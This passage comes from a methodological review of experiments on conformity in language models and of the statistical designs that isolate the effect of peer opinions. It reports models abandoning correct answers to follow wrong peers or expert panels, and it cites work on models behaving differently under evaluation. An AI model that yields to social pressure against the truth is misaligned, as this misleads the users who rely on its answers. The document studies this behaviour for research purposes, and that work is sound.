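| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.2% | 3.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 96.7% | 85.8% |

A researcher who tested Llama 3.3 70B only with this persona, the label and the textbook lines would have concluded that it conforms more than people do. Replacing the lines with symbols removed nearly all of the effect, as Bose would expect if the model was recalling the specific experiment. The Llama models made more mistakes with symbols than with lines when they answered alone, but on at most 10% of items, which is too few to explain a drop of 42 points. In gpt-oss-120B, most of the effect remained when symbols replaced the lines.

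The skeptical persona eliminated conformity in all three models. This is weak evidence about personality, because a sentence about valuing group harmony is close to an instruction to agree, and one about being comfortable disagreeing is close to an instruction to disagree. Bose therefore interprets both results as effects of particular sentences in the prompt.

### Conformity without a label

Other researchers have found considerable conformity in prompts that never mention Asch. *LLMs Trust Their Own*, the study of group membership, includes a line task in which each line is a row of equals signs. The prompt calls it a visual perception study, and seven participants with no group labels all choose the same wrong line. All five models with 8 billion parameters or fewer followed the group on more than 32% of the lines they had matched correctly on their own. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, never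 followed the group in Bose's unnamed line task.

In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) showed 12 open vision models (3 to 34 billion parameters) images of a reference and two options. They asked which option matched the reference in line length, colour or number of dots. They then added replies from up to ten earlier participants to the prompt, such as "I'm going with B", and asked for a single letter. As the number of wrong replies grew, the probability of the wrong answer rose in every model and came close to 100% in some.

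Added text cannot explain this effect, at least in Qwen2.5 32B, the model Bellina and colleagues examined most closely. The effect almost disappeared when half of the replies were correct and half were wrong, although the list was just as long. The design does not show whether the participants mattered, because the model never saw the same answers without them.

*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on this research, states that the models were right 100% of the time in isolation. The figure is 100% because Bellina and colleagues kept, for each model, only images on which its probability of a correct answer was 1. They left two models out of the line and dot tasks because even the easiest images did not meet this standard. The selection ensures that the models could do the task, but it doesn't show that they are perfect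 at it in general.

Hadar Shoval, Gigi and colleagues (2025), in *A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment*, gave GPT-4o three image tasks: choosing the circle most like a target, identifying a brain tumour, and judging a child's mental state from a drawing of a house. A user described being in a room with five other people and reported their answers one at a time. GPT-4o had to acknowledge each answer before giving its own. The table shows its accuracy over ten runs per condition.

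| Task | Peers | Alone | Five wrong peers | Four wrong peers, one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | Participants | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Brain tumour | Doctors | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Child's drawing | Licensed psychiatrists | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Hadar Shoval and colleagues conclude that conformity increases with diagnostic uncertainty. But the peers also became more expert as the tasks became more uncertain, and either change could have increased conformity. The drawing task also asked GPT-4o which option might indicate the child's mental state when it answered alone, but which option "describes the picture" when it saw peer opinions. This change in wording could explain some of the fall to 0%. With ten runs per condition, the difference between 50% and 40% is too small to distinguish from chance.

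### What could explain the different results

Llama 3.1 8B conformed in one unnamed line task but not in the other, so the choice of model cannot fully explain why Bose found no conformity without a label. Conformity does not require images either, since the lines made of equals signs were text.

Difficulty is a more likely explanation. Bose's prompts seem to have given the lengths as numbers, since the response quoted earlier mentions "15 units", and models can compare numbers easily. Rows of equals signs are harder to compare. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, models with up to 4 billion parameters matched only 48% of the lines correctly when answering alone, compared with 96% for models with at least 27 billion. If a model that scores 48% on three options guesses whenever it cannot tell, more than half of its correct answers are lucky guesses. Selecting only the correct answers keeps these guesses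 in the sample, and a list of participants could easily change them.

Bellina and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty directly by making the colours more alike. For Qwen2.5 32B, the rank correlation between difficulty and conformity was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match, even though the model classified every image correctly on its own. They also report that a model's confidence had no consistent effect. However, they measured confidence by the correct answer's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. That probability depends on how far the logit exceeds the other option's, so a high logit does not necessarily mean that the model strongly preferred the correct answer.

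The reply format may matter too. Bellina and colleagues required a single-letter answer, as did the main version of the text-based line task. When the models in that task could reason first, the number that conformed on more than 32% of lines fell from five to two. Bose's models could explain their answers in at least some responses, which may have helped them keep the correct answer. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving Llama 3.1 8B the same lines as numbers and as rows of characters, with and without reasoning, while keeping the peers the same.

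Recognition could also contribute to conformity when the prompt has no label, because all these prompts keep the textbook form. Bellina and colleagues point out that their models, like people, conformed more when the group was unanimous and when its members were scientists or judges rather than children. Most also conformed more when other participants would see the answer. But psychology texts describe these patterns in people, so a model that drew on such texts might reproduce them.

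Results that differ from the textbook findings in people are therefore better evidence that a model has not recognised the experiment. In people, the effect of a group levels off at about three or four members, but in most of the models Bellina and colleagues tested, it kept growing as the group got larger. One correct partner greatly reduced conformity in Asch's participants. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, replacing one of the seven wrong participants with a correct one barely changed average conformity, which went from 13.3% to 14.1%.

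Two earlier results support this. A model acting out Asch's result should choose an implausible word when a group does, but Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's frontier models did not. Hu and Qu's small models adopted wrong answers even when the prompt included no participants, so adopting a stated answer does not depend on recognising Asch's experiment.

### Checks for recognition

The simplest precaution is to leave out the experiment's name and words such as "conformity" and "group pressure". Words such as "study" and "Participant 7" are weaker cues. A researcher can test their effect by presenting the same answers as messages between colleagues. This also changes the source of the answers, and a model may trust colleagues more than strangers, so the solo and unattributed conditions need the same workplace setting.

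An invented task removes the familiar content but keeps the familiar setup, in which everyone else gives the same wrong answer. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) make a similar argument in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* about an experiment in which models earn points for choosing the same word as a partner. They argue that replacing the words with unusual characters would not hide the structure of the game, and that only a completely new game would. This is hard to do in conformity research, because a test of conformity needs a group that disagrees with the model. Several invented tasks are still better than one, provided that models answering alone find them about as easy as the original.

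Changing the label can show whether its effect comes from the model's knowledge of Asch's experiment or from the label's wording. The table gives the expected result for a model such as gpt-oss-120B, which conformed only when the prompt named the experiment.

| Label in the prompt | If the word "conformity" acts as an instruction | If knowledge of Asch drives the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The Asch conformity experiment | High conformity | High conformity |
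| Asch's 1956 study | Low | High |
| The Pellwick conformity experiment (an invented name) | High | Low |
| A study of anchoring (a deliberately wrong label) | Low | Low, unless the model recognises the set-up anyway |

Bose proposes testing a wrong label, where the prompt calls the conformity task a study of anchoring, but has not yet done so. The test would be most useful with models that already conform without a label. If their conformity disappeared under the wrong label, their behaviour would depend on how they classify the study. If it stayed the same, either the peers' answers or the structure of the prompt could be responsible.

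Researchers can also ask the model what the prompt is testing. Barrie and Törnberg described the word-matching game to 14 models and asked whether it resembled an existing social science model or theory. Most identified it as a coordination game, and many also predicted its outcome. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the models in the original experiment could have been reproducing published findings.

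The original experimenters, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), disagreed. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, they point out that a model can recognise a game without using that knowledge when it plays. The models described repeating a successful choice as the best move, but they cannot always have done so, because different pairs would then have settled on different words and the whole population would not have agreed on one. The models also assumed that they had a single opponent, although most research on such games involves large populations. The experimenters accept that it is hard to establish conclusively whether prior knowledge influenced the models.

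The same limits apply to conformity. A model asked about theories in social science may name Asch only because the question invites it to name a theory. A more neutral question, such as "What do you think this prompt was for?", would reduce this problem. The researcher should ask it only after the model has answered, and also after solo and placebo prompts, to see how often the model mentions Asch when there is nothing to recognise. A model may also recognise the experiment without mentioning Asch, just as Hu and Qu's models usually left out the peers when they explained their revisions. Self-reports are more useful for comparing prompts. If a model often names Asch after one version and almost never after another, but follows the group equally often in both, recognition is unlikely to be the main reason it conforms.

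## Statistical designs for isolating the social effect

A controlled peer experiment uses the same questions to estimate how much more a model's answers change when it sees peer opinions than when it sees a matched control. If the control is a content-free placebo, the difference includes the effects of both the asserted answer and its attribution to peers. If the control is the same answer without attribution, the difference is the source increment, which is the effect of attributing the answer to peers.

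The outcome on each question can be the probability of the answer the peers back, or a score of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The estimate is then a difference in differences:

(peers − solo) − (control − solo) = peers − control

If both conditions start from the same solo answer, the solo term cancels and researchers only have to compare the two second answers. When economists use difference in differences to compare, for example, a region that adopted a policy with one that did not, they have to assume that both would otherwise have followed the same trend. A conformity experiment does not need this assumption because a language model can answer the same question under both conditions. The solo answer still determines which questions count as initially correct.

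The solo term cancels for scores and probabilities, but not for distances, which ignore direction.

Leaving out a neutral-message control can reverse a conclusion. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) measured how strongly eight models showed biases such as over-optimistic planning. The models made decisions after no user message, a neutral message, or a message in which the user reasoned in a biased way. In Llama-3.1-8B, the biased message raised the average bias score by 0.051 compared with no message. But the neutral message raised it by 0.086, so the biased content lowered the score by 0.035. In GPT-4o, the neutral message raised the score by 0.019 and the biased content lowered it by 0.020, so an experiment without the neutral message would have found almost no effect.

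### Branching, randomising and crossing

The experimenter gives every condition the same starting point by asking the question once, saving the conversation with the model's answer, and continuing a separate copy under each condition. Hao and colleagues did this for their self-reflection and peer conditions. If each condition had its own solo answer, two conditions could start from different answers by chance. The solo terms would then no longer cancel, and the conditions would cover different sets of initially correct questions. Running the conditions one after another in a single conversation would be worse, because each answer could affect the next.

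The order of the options should vary at random between questions but stay the same across conditions for each question. A preference for the first option then affects the peer and control conditions alike. Weerasekara and colleagues reversed the options in a random half of cases for a similar reason.

The pushed answer, which the inserted text supports, needs the same treatment. Hu and Qu normally pushed the wrong option to which the model had already assigned the highest probability, which makes a change easier and gives each model a different target. When they chose the wrong option at random, the source increment was 12.8 points instead of 12.9 for the expert panel and −12.0 instead of −9.1 for numbered people, so the increments did not depend much on pushing the most likely wrong option. Drawing the pushed answer from all the options the model did not choose means that it is sometimes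 correct, so the same experiment can also measure beneficial revision.

A factorial design combines every level of one factor with every level of another. In an experiment on peer opinions, the two main factors are whether the text names speakers and whether it asserts an answer.

| | No answer asserted | B asserted |
|---|---|---|
| No speaker | "The question appears above." | "The answer is B." |
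| Speaker | "Person 1: I have read the question." | "Person 1: The answer is B." |

Suppose the harmful revision rates are 12% and 15% in the left column and 50% and 58% in the right. The source increment is 58 − 50 = 8 points. But mentioning a person who gives no answer also adds 15 − 12 = 3 points, so only 5 of the 8 points depend on the combination of a speaker and an answer. Statisticians call these 5 points the interaction. The ladder of conditions cannot measure it because none of its conditions includes people who give no answer.

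Some factors make sense only at one level of another factor. Expertise, for example, requires a speaker. Dubois and colleagues used a nested design in their study of sycophancy, varying the strength of a belief and who held it only in the versions that mentioned a belief. A peer experiment could similarly vary the speakers' expertise and number only in conditions with speakers.

### A paired example

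Suppose a model answers 200 questions correctly alone, then answers each again, once with a placebo and once with peers who back a wrong option.

| | Flips under peers | Keeps its answer under peers |
|---|---|---|
| Flips under placebo | 10 | 10 |
| Keeps its answer under placebo | 50 | 130 |

The harmful revision rate is 60/200 = 30% under peers and 20/200 = 10% under the placebo, so the effect is 20 percentage points.

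To calculate its uncertainty, the researcher scores each question +1 if the answer flips only under peers, −1 if it flips only under the placebo, and 0 otherwise. The average score is (50 − 10)/200 = 0.20. The variance is 60/200 − 0.20² = 0.26, so the standard error is √(0.26/200) = 0.036. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, from about 13 to 27 percentage points.

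McNemar's test uses only the 60 questions on which the two conditions disagree. If peers and placebo were equally likely to flip an answer, about 30 of the 60 answers should flip only with peers and about 30 only with the placebo. The test statistic is (50 − 10)²/(50 + 10) = 26.7. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and a value as high as 26.7 would occur by chance less than once in a million experiments.

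Pairing helps most when the same answers tend to flip under both conditions. In this example, ignoring the pairing would give an interval of 12.4 to 27.6 points, only slightly wider than the paired one, because the two conditions mostly flipped different answers. If all 20 answers that flipped under the placebo had also flipped under peers, the paired interval would narrow to 14.5 to 25.5 points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that, across 40 comparisons of models that had answered the same benchmark questions, a paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

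An 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level requires roughly 7.85 × variance / effect² questions. Detecting a 20-point effect with the variance above takes about 50 initially correct questions. Detecting a 5-point effect takes about 930 if the two conditions still disagree on 30% of questions. Researchers should calculate the variance from the paired differences, as in the example. Kotawala shows that the common shortcut of reducing the sample size for unpaired groups to allow for pairing gives half the required number when used with three popular formulas and tools. In one case, it gave 515 questions when 1,028 were needed.

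### Why two separate tests are not enough

Testing peers and placebo separately against a baseline does not show that peers matter more than added text, even if only the peer effect is significant, though this is a common inference. If 20 of 200 initially correct answers change after a re-ask, 30 after a placebo and 36 after peers, the test of whether peers matter more must compare the 36 with the 30.

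| Comparison | Flips only in the first condition | Flips only in the second | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo and re-ask | 25 | 15 | 0.11 |
| Peers and re-ask | 30 | 14 | 0.016 |
| Peers and placebo | 26 | 20 | 0.38 |

The peer effect is barely significant and the placebo effect narrowly misses significance, but the two differ by just 3 points, with a 95% interval of about −4 to 10. That difference, shown in the last row, is the only test of whether peers have more effect than the placebo, and it is inconclusive.

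### Answers that are not independent

These calculations treat each question as one independent observation, but many experiments collect several answers per question by repeating calls, using several agents or varying the wording. Answers to the same question tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of answers to different questions.

If each question has m answers whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the answers were independent. With 100 questions, ten calls per question and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 1,000 answers give about as much precision as 180 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust automatically for any correlation from none to perfect. In a paired experiment, the relevant correlation is between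 the *differences* on the same question. Pairing removes the effect of a question's general difficulty, but the differences may still be correlated because peers may have more effect on some questions than on others.

Correcting for clustering can make little difference to an interval. Hao and colleagues calculated their strict-conformity rate, the share of answers that stayed the same after self-reflection but switched to a peer's, from 3,277 agent-question pairs on 1,040 questions. Their clustered interval is 27.5% to 31.2%, compared with about 27.7% to 30.9% if all the pairs had been independent. The correction can also change conclusions, as it did when Kotawala examined nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten of a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test with 14 subject categories. Four of the gaps were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably when questions were treated as independent,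 and six were too small when questions were clustered by subject.

The question-level bootstrap is a simple way to allow for clustering:

1. Draw questions at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many questions as the original. Some questions will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Each time a question is drawn, include all its answers from every agent, call and condition.
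3. Calculate the peer effect in the new sample.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Hao and colleagues used 20,000 such samples. The resampled unit should be whatever the observations share, which is not always the question. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) resamples source tables in one comparison because its 154 test cases were built from only 24 of them. A conformity experiment that asks several questions about the same passage should likewise resample passages.

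No statistical method can make up for having very few questions. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) analyses 84 answers to each of 20 items. For one effect on harmful replies, a standard large-sample test gave p = 0.025, while a clustered bootstrap gave p = 0.18. The effect had the same direction in 99.5% of the bootstrap samples, but some samples contained so few harmful replies that their standard errors became unstable. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result, though a safer conclusion is that 20 items are too few to tell whether the effect is real. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points and recommends a Bayesian model that includes the clusters.

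Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's study also has this limitation because it uses only ten sentences. Its 100 answers per condition measure the effect on each of those sentences well, but they provide much weaker evidence about how models would respond to other sentences.

### A mixed-effects logistic model

A regression model can take account of questions, datasets and models at the same time. Hu and Qu fitted this one:

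log odds of a harmful flip = baseline + source + model + dataset + question

The odds of a flip are its probability divided by the probability of no flip, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. The source term is the effect of interest, such as the effect of an expert panel compared with an unattributed answer. The last three terms are random effects, which let flip rates differ across models, datasets and questions. The regression estimates how widely each effect varies.

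For a given question and model, the expert panel multiplied the odds of a harmful flip by an estimated 2.40 (95% interval 2.25 to 2.57). This odds ratio would raise a 10% chance of a flip to 21%, a 50% chance to 71%, and a 90% chance to 96%. The overall revision rates of 66.5% and 79.4% give a smaller odds ratio, 1.94, because averaging over questions with very different flip rates brings an odds ratio closer to 1.

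The narrow interval depends on the assumption that the panel changes the log odds equally across models, datasets and questions. A random slope relaxes this assumption by letting the effect vary. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests adding such slopes when each item appears in several conditions, unless the regression fails to converge. When Hu and Qu let the effect of the source vary between models, the odds ratio rose to 2.89 (2.70 to 3.09). They describe this as essentially unchanged, although 2.89 lies outside the original interval.

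The effects also vary between datasets. Attributing the answers to numbered people lowered the harmful revision rate by 15 points on TruthfulQA but raised it by 16 on a set of geometry problems, so the average drop of nine points does not describe both datasets.

### What six models can establish

The expert panel raised the harmful revision rate in all six models that Hu and Qu tested. If the panel had no effect and each model's rate were equally likely to rise or fall, the probability of all six rising would be (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or 0.016 (a one-sided sign test). This is reasonable evidence that the panel tends to raise the rate, though three of the models are from the Qwen family and may behave alike. Counting each of the four model families once gives weaker evidence, with a probability of 1/16.

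The sign test ignores the size of the effect, which varied enormously. The odds ratios below come from each model's average rates.

| Model | Points added by the expert panel | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7 | 26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.6 | 1.1 |

If these six were a random sample of similar models, the average increment would be 12 points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 24. The range for a single new model would be wider, from about −20 to 44 points. These figures are rough, because the models are not a random sample and the calculation assumes a normal distribution. They still show that six models are a weak basis for predicting the effect on another, even when the effect on each of the six is well measured. The odds ratios in the table run from 1.1 to 26, so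 the interval of 2.25 to 2.57 is too narrow to describe models in general.

Hu and Qu also averaged the panel's effect across the 42 combinations of model and dataset, which gave 16.1 points (8.7 to 23.5). This interval is more realistic because it reflects differences between the combinations, but it is probably still too narrow, since the combinations reuse the same six models.

The table also shows that comparisons between models depend on the scale. The panel added more points in Gemma-2-9B than in Qwen2.5-3B, but it multiplied the odds by more in Qwen2.5-3B. The two scales differ most near a ceiling. In Qwen2.5-7B, the unattributed lines had left little room for a further increase, so the panel's 3.6 points were almost half of what remained possible. In Mistral, a similar increase of 2.7 points was a small share of the remaining room.

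Percentage points show how many answers change, which is usually what matters in practice. Ceilings affect odds ratios less, but odds ratios can make tiny changes look large. A claim that peers have more effect on uncertain questions than on firm ones may hold on only one of these scales. It is therefore best to report the underlying rates along with both measures, and to choose tasks or numbers of peers that keep the control rate well below 100%.

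### Prompt wording as a source of uncertainty

A researcher who tests one wording of the peer prompt and one of the placebo learns about those two texts, but usually wants to know about peer opinions in general. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) connects this problem to what Clark (1973) called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", in which psychologists treated the particular words in an experiment as if they were the only ones of interest. Researchers can address the problem by testing several wordings and treating them as a random sample of those they could have written.

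Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies this idea to evaluations of language models. Questions and wordings count as random factors, while models and temperatures count as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately. For a paired experiment, a simplified version of the calculation is

variance of the estimated effect = (variance between questions / number of questions) + (variance between wordings / number of wordings)

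Only the first part shrinks as the number of questions grows. Suppose the true peer effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the differences between questions vary as in the paired example. With one wording and 200 questions, the standard error is 6.2 points. Testing 2,000 questions with the same wording reduces it only to 5.1. Dividing the original 200 questions among ten wordings reduces it to 3.9 with no extra calls.

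Pagliaro (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, separated statistical and systematic uncertainty for eleven biases in eight models. The statistical uncertainty came from sampling a limited number of answers, and the systematic uncertainty came from how the prompts worded the task. The systematic uncertainty was larger for most of the biases. Many effects were significant in an analysis of individual trials but not in a more conservative test that compared results across wordings.

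Suppose five wordings of a peer prompt and its matched placebo, each tested on a different set of 200 questions, give effects of 28, 22, 20, 17 and 3 points, an average of 18. Pooling all 1,000 questions gives an interval of about 15 to 21 points, while treating each wording as one observation gives 6 to 30. The second interval is wider because the five effects differ far more than chance alone would explain. Their variance is 86.5, and sampling error for 200 questions accounts for only about 13 of it. The remaining 73.5 is variance in the true effect between wordings, a standard deviation of about 8.6 points.

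That subtraction matters because some of the variation between wordings is noise. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), a test of social bias, results were unstable in 10.5% of cases across three matched wordings and in 6.3% across identical calls. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance in creative output to repeated sampling alone, and notes that an analysis with one answer per prompt can mistake this variance for an effect of the prompt.

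Prompt wording doesn't always matter much. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Messing found that accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and that wording contributed 2.7% of the variance of the estimated score. Two of Hu and Qu's tests of the same six unattributed lines differed by 22 points, so conformity experiments seem more sensitive to wording.

The wordings must all test the same condition. Messing requires them to share the task, the inserted content, the answer format and the scoring. "Person 1 chose B" and "Person 1 picked B" could be two wordings of one condition, but "Expert 1 chose B" is a different condition, and averaging its results with the others would hide the effect of expertise.

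### Selecting questions by their outcomes

Experiments on harmful revision keep only the questions that the model first answered correctly. Some of those answers were lucky guesses, which tend to become wrong when the model answers again. This raises the harmful revision rate in every condition, but within one model it doesn't bias the comparison between the peer and control conditions if both use the same solo answers. Comparing two models is harder, since each has its own set of initially correct questions. One solution is to repeat the comparison on the questions that both answered correctly.

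Selecting cases by an answer given *after* the conditions diverge causes bias, and Hao and colleagues' strict-conformity rate selects cases this way. In the paired example, 180 of the 200 answers stayed the same under the placebo. Of those 180, 50 (28%) flipped when the model saw peer opinions, well above the effect of 20 points.

Comparisons between harmful and beneficial revision must also account for how many peers support the agent's first answer. Hao and colleagues used standardisation, calculating the rate at which agents adopted a peer's answer separately for those with zero, one, two and three supporting peers. They then averaged these rates using the same weights for initially correct and initially wrong agents. After this adjustment, the rate of beneficial adoption was 8.75 points higher than the rate of harmful adoption (95% interval 4.27 to 13.44).

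### Many comparisons, and claims of no effect

An experiment with four kinds of speaker and six models has 24 comparisons with the control. If no speaker had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 would be 71%. Holm's correction limits this risk. It compares the smallest of the 24 p-values with 0.05/24, the next smallest with 0.05/23, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If a researcher names one main comparison in advance, that comparison needs no correction.

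Randomly shuffling labels can show how large an effect chance alone would produce. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines whether features of a prompt, such as its syntax or choice of verb, affect how well models agree when they grade the same answers. Grouping prompts by these features explained 26% to 48% of the variance. The paper then shuffled the labels 10,000 times within each experiment and family of prompts, and the random groupings explained just as much. In a conformity experiment, the equivalent test randomly swaps the "peers" and "placebo" labels within each question.

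The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof of no effect. As Kotawala notes, a gap that a benchmark is too small to detect does not show that two models are equal. To claim that peers make no meaningful difference, a researcher has to say in advance how small an effect would count as negligible, and then show that the true effect is probably within that margin. The usual equivalence test does this by checking whether the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because the test consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end.)

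In the earlier example with 36 flips under peers and 30 under the placebo, the 90% interval was about −3 to 9 points. With a margin of 5 points, this result shows neither a difference nor equivalence. If peers had no effect and the two conditions disagreed on 30% of questions, an experiment would need about 1,000 initially correct questions for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 5 points, and almost 2,900 for equivalence within 3 points.

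Hao and colleagues' comparison of majority votes comes closer to supporting a claim of no effect. The difference in accuracy between full-reasoning debate and self-reflection was 0.00 points, with a 95% interval of −0.59 to 0.59. The 90% interval is about ±0.49, so the result would have passed an equivalence test with a margin of one point, and would have narrowly passed with a margin of half a point. This result applies only to average accuracy, because debate corrected some majority answers and made the same number wrong.

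### A compact design

A design for measuring both the full peer effect and the source increment in one model could have these steps:

1. Choose 1,000 questions and write ten matched sets of prompts, each with its own wording of every condition. Assign 100 questions to each set at random. Before running anything, name the main comparison and the margin for a negligible effect.
2. Ask each question once and save the answer. Draw the pushed answer at random from the options the model did not choose.
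3. Continue from the saved answer in five separate calls, one for a re-ask and one for each cell of the speaker-by-answer table. Keep the option order, pushed answer and final request the same in all five.
4. Repeat the re-ask on a subset of questions to measure how much identical calls vary. If the answers are free text, use a judge model that cannot see the peer context.
5. Among the initially correct questions that received a wrong pushed answer, subtract the flip rate under the unattributed answer from the rate under the attributed one. Do the same with the content-free text in place of the unattributed answer.
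6. Calculate these differences separately for each of the ten prompt sets, and use the spread of the ten results for the interval. Fit a mixed-effects model as a second analysis, with an effect of the source that can vary between wordings.

This takes 6,000 calls per model, plus the repeated re-asks. If the model first answers 700 questions correctly and the effects vary as in the examples above, the interval would be the estimate plus or minus about 6 points. That is precise enough to detect an increment like the expert panel's 12.9 points, but not one of 2 or 3 points. To draw conclusions about models in general, a researcher would need to repeat the experiment on many models from different families, and would learn more from adding models than from adding questions.
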